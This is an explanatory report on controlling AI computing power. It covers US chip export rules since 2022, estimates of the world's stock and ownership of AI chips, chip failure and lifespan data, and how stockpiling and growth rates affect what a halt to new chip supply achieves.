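# Proliferation of AI Hardware and the Durability of Control over Computing Power

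## What does controlling computing power mean, and why do chips already sold matter?

In AI policy, controlling computing power (or "compute") means regulating who can obtain and use the specialised chips that companies use to build and run AI models. The United States has done this since October 2022, chiefly by requiring a licence to ship the most powerful chips to China. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that governments could use this control for much more, including slowing AI development as a whole.

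Control over computing power works best on chips that nobody has bought yet. By the end of 2025, the five largest AI chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Most of those chips will keep working for years.

### Chips, training runs and units of measurement

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used to draw images on screens and which researchers adopted for training neural networks in the early 2010s. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines developed from these GPUs, while Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom designs. At full load, one such chip uses roughly a kilowatt of electricity, about as much as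 a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022.

Companies use these chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing a vast body of text or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to produce a chatbot's reply. One training run takes far more compute than one reply, but there are so many replies that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of the workload there. The difference matters a lot to regulators because training a leading model ties up a huge installation for weeks or months, whereas a copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, which could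 be almost anywhere.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In mid-2026 Epoch AI put the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and real training might achieve 30 per cent of that, a fraction known as utilisation. Sastry and colleagues use both figures in a cost estimate. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 53,000 years to train Grok 4, and a hundred thousand of them would need a little over six months.

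Developers therefore use clusters, which are groups of chips with links fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, and slow links would leave them idle while they wait. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an analysis in which about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, a third from longer runs and 27 per cent from better chips. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

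The usual unit for adding up chips of different ages is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents.

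This measures theoretical speed, and it can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when the 8-bit count grew 2.6-fold. US law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

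### Why governments can control the supply

Software, data and finished models are files, so anyone with a copy can make another, and a government can do little to get them back. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued in 2020 that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for export control, which leaves hardware as the remaining target.

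Sastry and colleagues built a theory on that observation. They argue that large AI installations are detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated.

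That last property, the concentration of the supply chain, matters most in practice. Nvidia's designs account for over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's estimate, with Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei well behind. Most of these companies have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and that was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto the silicon. Sastry and colleagues compare this with nuclear technology, where each of the sensitive goods on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

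The US government sets the rules even though TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch. It does so partly by agreement with allies and partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licence requirements to chips that foreign factories make with US equipment.

Huawei is the large exception. Upstream controls cut it off from TSMC, and it now builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Those chips made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Some commentators cited by Sastry and colleagues think the US controls pushed China towards independence sooner, while others point out that Beijing was working towards it long before 2022. Either way, the market is concentrated now but could become less so.

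### Before the sale, after the sale, during use

Before a chip is sold, a government can cap production or refuse an export licence. The US agency that handles these licences is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, which also writes and enforces chip export rules. At this stage BIS has few companies to watch and can simply block the export. It can also require checks that are practical only before the chips ship. For example, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of each batch before it leaves for China.

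After the sale, control takes the form of conditions on where the chip may go, who may use it and to whom the owner may resell it. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the original shipment, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. But BIS can enforce the law only if it learns that a chip has moved and has some power over the company that moved it. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, but they admit that nobody has settled how to put a cheap, tamper-resistant identifier on each chip.

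Control during use means monitoring data centres. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much compute each customer uses, and a government can require them to verify customers' identities and report very large jobs. A 2023 executive order required US developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations; President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Finding out what a customer is computing is much harder, because the chip receives only low-level instructions and the work is often commercially secret. More speculative proposals would give each chip a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it.

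Different parties may hold these powers. The exporting country licenses the sale, the country where the data centre is located can send inspectors, and only the operator sees the workload from day to day.

### US chip rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS prohibited the unlicensed sale to China of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted exports of the equipment for making them.
- October 2023: after Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed within the limits, BIS rewrote the technical criteria to catch them and, as CSET explained at the time, extended the controls to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere.
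- January 2025: BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a tiered licensing scheme for the whole world, which the Trump administration declined to enforce from May 2025 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from a law firm, formally rescinded for the most part in November 2026.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, with a TPP below 21,000, on condition that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay within half of what US customers receive.
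- November 2026: BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will serve a data centre providing significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

The 2022 rule applied according to the chips' country of destination. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the location of the buyer's headquarters as a criterion, and in November 2026 it added the data centre's customers. CSET had noted in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers based elsewhere, including American ones. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the new rule is meant to prevent this kind of workaround, and McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described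 it as closing a loophole. The gap remained open for three years, during which the stock of chips available for rent grew several times over.

US policy has moved in both directions. In 2026 the government made it easier to sell a fairly powerful chip to buyers in China, and ten months later it made it harder for a Chinese company to rent one housed in a third country.

### What a sale takes away

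Existing controls are meant to deny compute to rivals. BIS says its rules are needed to "maintain the United States' technological superiority", and the 2023 controls had the narrower stated aim of limiting China's use of large-scale AI for weapons. For these purposes, an H100 in an American company's data centre in Ohio is a problem only if a rival is renting it.

The other use is to keep an international limit on AI development possible. Countries that agreed to such a limit would want to check on each other, and chips, unlike algorithms, are objects that an inspector can count. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual quota on chip production and a "compute reserve" that would buy up new chips and release them at a chosen pace. They disagree among themselves about whether such measures are wise, and they warn that the measures would give sweeping power to whoever ran them. For this use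 the H100 in Ohio does matter, because a limit would have to cover the leading countries' own data centres.

Both purposes raise the same worry, that control is easiest before a chip is sold. Until then, a government can block access by refusing the sale. Afterwards, the chip can be resold, moved across a border, or used by a new customer over the internet, and a government has to find it before doing anything about it. Later licensing decisions don't change how many chips have already been sold. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their compute reserve, which would slow the growth of compute without affecting access to existing compute. They also expect control to weaken over time as better methods get more out of the same hardware.

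A serious counterargument is that old chips matter less and less as new ones outpace them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales, measured in computing power, grow by a constant factor *g* each year and no chip ever wears out, the share of total computing power in chips more than *T* years old is *g* to the power of −*T*. With *g* at 2.5, chips more than a year old make up 40 per cent of the total, those more than two years old 16 per cent, and those more than three years old about 6 per cent. A government that lost track of every chip sold up to today, but controlled every chip sold after that, would control five-sixths of the world's AI computing power within two years.

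The historical record fits this reasonably well. According to Epoch AI, older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. The decline looks slower than under the formula because each generation keeps selling for some time. Leading developers drop old hardware at a similar pace, with a median of 3.9 years from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it.

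After two years at this rate, the total stock is a little over six times as large and the original chips make up 16 per cent of it, but they can still do everything they could at the start. The reply also holds only if the new chips are under control and keep coming. The second condition is awkward for anyone who hopes for an international limit, since a halt to production would end the growth that makes the old chips unimportant.

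## How much AI hardware exists, and who owns it?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with a combined rated speed of about 20 million H100s. That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and it is well above the 15 million that Epoch AI had reported in January 2026. Most of the difference is probably timing, since the last quarter of 2025 alone added around 4 million. (The number of physical chips is also about 20 million, but only by coincidence: slow older chips and fast new ones happen to average out near the speed of an H100.)

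Not all of these chips were running. Vendors record a sale when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation takes weeks or months after that. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and use is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. On these estimates, between a fifth and two-fifths of the hardware sold was still on its way to a data centre or waiting there for installation.

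The stock has grown a lot since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected that year's spending to support a two- to threefold increase in capacity, which would bring the total to 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI also estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about half the capacity of all the TPUs Google owned at the start of the year.

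### Counting chips from revenue

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it starts with the AI computing revenue that the company reports every quarter, which came to $102 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. It splits that revenue between chip models based on executives' statements to investors, then divides each part by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts. For the third quarter of 2024, this method gives about 791,000 H100s and H200s sold, with a 90 per cent range of 676,000 to 930,000.

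One good check on the result is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is slightly too high, and 2.5 million Blackwell chips, which is about 15 per cent too low.

Epoch AI uses other methods for the other designers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65 per cent of that came from custom accelerators, and Google accounted for perhaps 90 per cent of those, so Google spent roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, which gives about $12,000 for a TPUv7. For Huawei, it combines outside estimates, which disagree. Two research firms put 2025 production of Ascend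 chips at 700,000 and about 800,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China.

These estimates can be badly wrong for a single product. Epoch AI (2026) inferred from data-centre construction that Amazon owned 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut the figure to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own number. Earlier in the year it had raised its estimate of Google's TPU capacity by 36 per cent. The estimate of the world total is more reliable. Removing 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, each about two-thirds as fast as an H100, lowers it by only around 4 per cent, and Nvidia's chips, the largest component, are also the best documented.

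### How fast the stock is growing

The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A summary of the same data, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90 per cent range of 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. The stock tripled in 2025.

The stock has grown faster than new sales, which have grown 2.5-fold a year, because it was tiny before the surge of 2023 and each year's sales were large beside it. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will soon slow to about the same rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

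### Five companies own most of it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five big US data-centre companies known as hyperscalers, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. I wouldn't lean on the exact percentages, 

since Epoch AI's newsletter described the same rise as one from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds, but the direction is clear in both versions.

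Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs. Meta held about 2.3 million.

Epoch AI estimates each buyer's share of Nvidia's chips from Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. The five hyperscalers account for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but their share of all compute is higher because Google and Amazon also keep the custom chips they design.

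Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading hyperscalers. Their share has fallen even though they own more chips than before, because the rest of the world bought faster. In 2025, US restrictions interrupted Nvidia's official sales to China, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute there, at least by rated speed.

### Owning, hosting and using a chip

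The company that owns a chip often isn't the one that uses it, and a third company may run the building. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, holds several hundred thousand Trainium2 chips that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built for its own models. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its own customers. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. It uses "ownership" loosely, because outside investors or a joint venture may hold part of the legal title.

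Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the other side, the compute that five leading developers had at their disposal in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
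| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 per cent of the compute in operation if 16 million were running, or about half if only 12 million were. The rest is used for, among other things, the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds, smaller developers' models, and models that anyone can download and run. A rule that covered only the five best-equipped developers would therefore miss a large part of the world's AI compute. A rule for the five largest owners would reach most of it, including nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic use.

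Epoch AI expects the use of computing power to become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, growing faster than the world's total, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster still.

### Chips that are missing or in the wrong column

These totals leave out some hardware. Epoch AI excludes Nvidia's gaming cards, though some people use them for AI, and treats sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre card, as zero. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, but the missing early chips would add little computing power because sales have grown so quickly. Epoch AI also omits the custom chips of Meta and Microsoft, which make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. But it doesn't subtract retired chips, which inflates the total slightly.

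Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia earned revenue on them, but they are counted under the wrong owner. The 5 per cent figure for China excludes them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China. The China figure also excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, which count towards the cloud company that owns them. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how many of these there are.

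### Why rated speed can mislead

The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 therefore counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Memory often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H200 is more useful for inference than its rating indicates.

Epoch AI's conversion probably overstates Huawei's computing power. It counts an Ascend 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, but Epoch AI warns that the chips may not reach their rated speed in practice. If they fall well short, China's share of usable compute, excluding smuggled and rented chips, is below 5 per cent, and Huawei may not supply China with more computing power than Nvidia does.

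The unit is good enough for comparing Google with China, where the gap is about fivefold, but it is much less reliable for judging whether a particular stock of chips could do a particular job.

### Where the chips are

US companies build data centres in many countries, so ownership is a poor guide to location. Using customs records and domestic production figures, Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including chips China makes itself), and roughly 18 per cent elsewhere.

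The estimates of 10 per cent in China and 5 per cent under Chinese ownership use different methods and cover different periods. Smuggled chips may explain part of the gap. The ownership estimate left out Chinese designers other than Huawei, which may also explain part of it.

Data on individual sites are patchier. In a 2025 study of the world's AI supercomputers for Epoch AI, Pilz and colleagues found that companies, rather than governments or universities, controlled 80 per cent of the computing power (Superintelligence, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*). Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems. Coverage has large gaps even in the United States, and in early 2026 Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres covered only a minority of the world's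 stock.

Compute is also far less concentrated by site than by owner. Epoch AI counted about 300,000 H100-equivalents in the largest data centre in June 2025, less than 5 per cent of the world total. A government could reach most of the stock through five companies, but inspecting it in person would mean visiting many buildings.

### The small owners

Hyperscalers and Chinese companies together held about 76 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. The rest belonged to a mixed group that Epoch AI can't fully break down. The most important are probably the "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest of dozens. Businesses that want to keep their data in-house buy their own chips, and so do national laboratories. Nvidia made around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025 to what it calls "sovereign AI", projects supported by governments outside the United States,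 although companies seem to own most of that hardware.

The computing power held by owners other than the five hyperscalers grew more than sixfold between March 2024 and the end of 2025, even though their share of the world stock fell from 37 to 29 per cent. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to a world stock of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2024, of which these other owners had roughly 0.9 million. By the end of 2025 they had about 5.8 million out of 20 million.

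The share may not keep falling. Epoch AI notes that customers outside the top five led the growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter ending January 2026.

Percentage shares are the natural measure for a government that wants to keep a rival behind, but absolute numbers matter more to one that wants to prevent a particular training run. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100-equivalents. A single well-connected cluster of that many chips, running at 30 per cent utilisation, could repeat the training of Grok 4 in a little over three months.

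## How much does a halt to new supply achieve once chips are in use?

If a government stops new chips from reaching a country, the chips already there keep running. What the halt achieves depends on how fast everyone else adds chips and how fast the old ones stop working. One line of arithmetic covers both:

*next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + new chips*

The stock is the total computing power of all working chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Retired chips are those that break beyond repair or that their owners switch off for good during the year. New chips are those that enter use during the year, whoever made them. A second-hand sale doesn't change the world's stock, though it can move computing power from one country's stock to another's.

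Suppose all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were working. If owners retire 1 million of them in 2026 and install 31 million new ones, the stock at the end of the year is 50 million, the middle of the range Epoch AI expects. The growth factor, *g*, is the new stock divided by the old one, which is 2.5 in this case.

If the stock grows by a factor of *g* every year, today's chips make up at most 1/*g*^*t* of it after *t* years, and less once some of them have retired.

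If the world's computing power keeps growing at its recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up at most 30 per cent of it after one year, 9 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, the figures are 77, 59 and 46 per cent. A government that controlled every new chip but no old ones would control half the world's computing power after seven months in the fast case, and after two years and eight months in the slow one.

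### When one country loses its supply

Suppose a country has 5 per cent of the world's computing power, roughly the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. If it gets no more chips, none of its chips break, and the rest of the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, its share falls to 5 / (5 + 95 × 3.3), or about 1.6 per cent, after one year and to about 0.5 per cent after two.

The country still has as much computing power as it had before the halt. Five per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 1 million. These chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in a little under three weeks if they ran in one well-connected cluster at 30 per cent utilisation, and they could do it just as quickly two years later. The halt only keeps the country from matching the much larger training runs that others can carry out by then.

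### What makes a chip stop working

A chip in a data centre can break, wear out, or become too troublesome to run because its owner can't get parts or current software. Public data on all three are scarce, and people often quote the same few figures as if they all measured one thing.

The longest record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, puts the average time before a Titan GPU failed at about 2.8 years and, on that basis, assumes that the world loses 30 per cent of its computing power every year.

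That is hard to reconcile with the number of GPUs that failed. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical analysis of Titan's records, covers 19,319 GPUs. It counts 3,093 whose first failure was an uncorrectable memory error and 1,127 whose first failure was losing their internal connection to the computer. The other 78 per cent had neither kind of failure while Titan was in service. Spread over Titan's working life, the failures come to between 3 and 4 per cent of GPUs a year. The 2.8 years may be the average age at failure of only the GPUs that failed, which would make it a poor guide to how long a typical GPU lasts.

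Many of the failures didn't start in the processor. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links both kinds to faulty resistors on the circuit board, which often led the operators to replace the GPU. A GPU's position in the cabinet also affected how long it lasted. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that over 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom cages survived for three years. After six years, survival in those cages was above 90 per cent in the best-cooled positions and above 60 per cent in the worst-cooled.

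For newer chips, the most useful figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, equivalent to one per GPU every nine years. From the same run, Shilov, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, calculates a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year, or about 27 per cent over three years, and suspects the rate rises after the first year. Newer chips may also be less robust than their predecessors. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), citing earlier measurements, gives the average time between memory errors on an H100 as less than a third of that on an A100, the previous generation.

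But a failure in these records is usually an interruption, and the chip often goes back into use. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 A40, A100 and H100 GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days. Operators could clear most kinds of error by resetting the GPU or rebooting its machine. The average machine was available 99.5 per cent of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. These GPUs were used less heavily than those of a commercial AI company, though. The A100s were busy about half the time, and the H100s, which were still new, only a fifth.

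Cui and colleagues also describe a form of wear that an owner can monitor. These GPUs have spare rows of memory, and when a row goes bad, the chip substitutes a spare. Once a section of memory has no spares left, the substitution fails, and operators replace GPUs that keep reporting this failure.

An ageing stock of chips becomes awkward to use for large training runs long before most of the chips die, because one fault can stop work on a whole cluster. Meta restarted the training of an earlier model, OPT-175B, more than 105 times on 992 A100s, about once every 14 hours. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job needs between 5 and 20 per cent more GPUs than it would if none failed. That is a real burden on whoever runs the chips, but a modest one if a government is hoping that old chips will become useless.

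### Repair without the manufacturer

In China, small companies repair restricted Nvidia chips that the manufacturer can't legally repair or replace there. Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a three-year warranty. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found around a dozen of these companies. One handled up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another could repair 200 a month.

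One firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair, and the other charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. People in the trade said a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Some of the chips they saw had been running day and night for years.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter", but the customers evidently disagree. Software probably becomes a problem more slowly than parts do. New releases eventually drop support for old chips, but an owner can keep using the last release that supports them, without later improvements.

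### How long is a working life?

Epoch AI assumes that AI chips typically last three to six years. Critics of the AI industry's accounting argue for two or three years, according to SpaceDaily, while Nvidia defends four to six. Much of that dispute is about how long a chip is worth the cost of the electricity to run it, rather than how long it can work.

The often-repeated claim that chips last three years "at most" has a weak origin. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous Google engineer, apparently in a paid interview for investors. He contrasts it with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full load, and with a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that Amazon had never retired a server with A100s, which came out in 2020. The Titan supercomputer was closed while most of its GPUs still worked, because newer machines did more work for the same money.

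While the stock of chips is growing fast, disagreement about how long they last has little effect on the estimated total. In its estimate of Nvidia's installed computing power, Epoch AI assumed an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, then tested averages of three and nine years. Estimated growth was 2.3-fold a year in both tests, and the three-year life lowered the total by only about a quarter.

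After a halt, the amount of computing power that remains depends heavily on how long chips last. The table below shows the share of the original computing power that still works, assuming the same standard deviation and sales that had grown 2.5-fold a year before they stopped.

| Average life of a chip | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 83% | 33% | 4% | under 1% |
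| 5 years | 96% | 73% | 29% | 1% |
| 10 years | over 99% | over 99% | 97% | 71% |

The losses come late because the stock has grown so fast that about 60 per cent of its computing power is in chips less than a year old. Half the computing power is gone about four years after the halt if chips last five years on average, or nine years if they last ten.

The effect of a halt on shares of the world's stock depends on how fast the stock grows elsewhere. If the world's stock grows only 1.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up 8 per cent of it after five years with an average life of five years, and 26 per cent with an average life of ten. At 3.3-fold growth, they will make up less than 0.3 per cent in either case.

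### Buying before the rule takes effect

A buyer who expects a halt can stockpile chips first. Doubling its stock delays the fall in its share of the world's stock by as long as the world's stock takes to double, which is seven months if that stock grows 3.3-fold a year and two years and eight months if it grows 1.3-fold. The buyer keeps the extra computing power for as long as the chips work.

Chinese companies tried this with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the US limits. Its TPP is 2,368, about 15 per cent of an H100's, but its memory is fast. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, rates it 20 per cent faster than an H100 at inference. Nvidia sold about 1 million in 2024. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025.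 IFP estimated that this was roughly 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double the number in the country.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a ban, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried by KrASIA. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. In April the US government imposed a licence requirement, and Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch AI records $4.6 billion of H20 sales that spring, or about 400,000 chips at its estimated price of $11,400 each. So the rule stopped most of the rush order, although the government allowed sales again that summer.

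A stockpile can also supply companies other than the one that built it. Chen reports in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* that Tencent and Alibaba bought GPUs from ByteDance after the ban, and puts ByteDance's stockpile at about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion). That figure looks high if the stockpile was all H20s, since it would equal about four-fifths of Nvidia's H20 revenue from 2024 and the spring of 2025.

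Buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had more time. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) describes nine months of signals that controls were coming before the US government announced them on 2 December 2024, and full compliance was not required until 31 December. Chinese companies bought about 6 million stacks of memory before the announcement and 7 million more in the month after it. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

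On paper, those chips would have the combined speed of about 1.2 million H100s. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, including some that Huawei had already built with this memory.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025. They also found that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies, the silicon at the centre of the chip, from TSMC in violation of the controls. Without that second stockpile, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower.

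Later events fit the idea that the stockpile postponed a shortage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, September 2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of a new Ascend card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. Memory was also scarce outside China, so the controls were not the only cause. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT was about to start making a more advanced type of HBM, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, against around 70 per cent at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). In November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping its own brand from a source it didn't name (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

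Stockpiled equipment has a longer effect than stockpiled parts because it keeps producing. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. They recommend that the United States give as little notice of new controls as possible, even if that means less agreement with allies. But Patel and colleagues note that when Japan and the Netherlands adopt matching controls months late, or never, Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment from those countries.

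### When growth slows or stops

The reassuring numbers all depend on fast growth, which may not last. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. The forecast has been fairly accurate so far, if anything a little low. Dean predicted 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million.

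Dean expected limited capacity in chip factories to slow the growth in chip production after 2027, from about 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Chips would still improve by around 1.35-fold a year, so the computing power added each year would grow about 1.7-fold. If the total stock of computing power came to grow at the same rate, today's chips could make up 59 per cent of the stock after one year, 35 per cent after two and about 20 per cent after three.

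Growth in the stock of chips can slow to 1.3-fold a year even if sales hold steady. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, added 30 million a year and retired none, the stock would grow 1.6-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. The original chips would still be 36 per cent of the total after three years.

If chip production stopped worldwide, new chips would no longer reduce the old chips' share of the total, and the stock would shrink only as chips were retired. If Anyone Builds It, a book that calls for an international stop to the development of superhuman AI, has a draft treaty on its website that allows production to continue under monitoring but lists a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback. The treaty's notes describe chip factories as a more lasting danger than chip sales, on the grounds that a chip's life cycle is typically only a few years.

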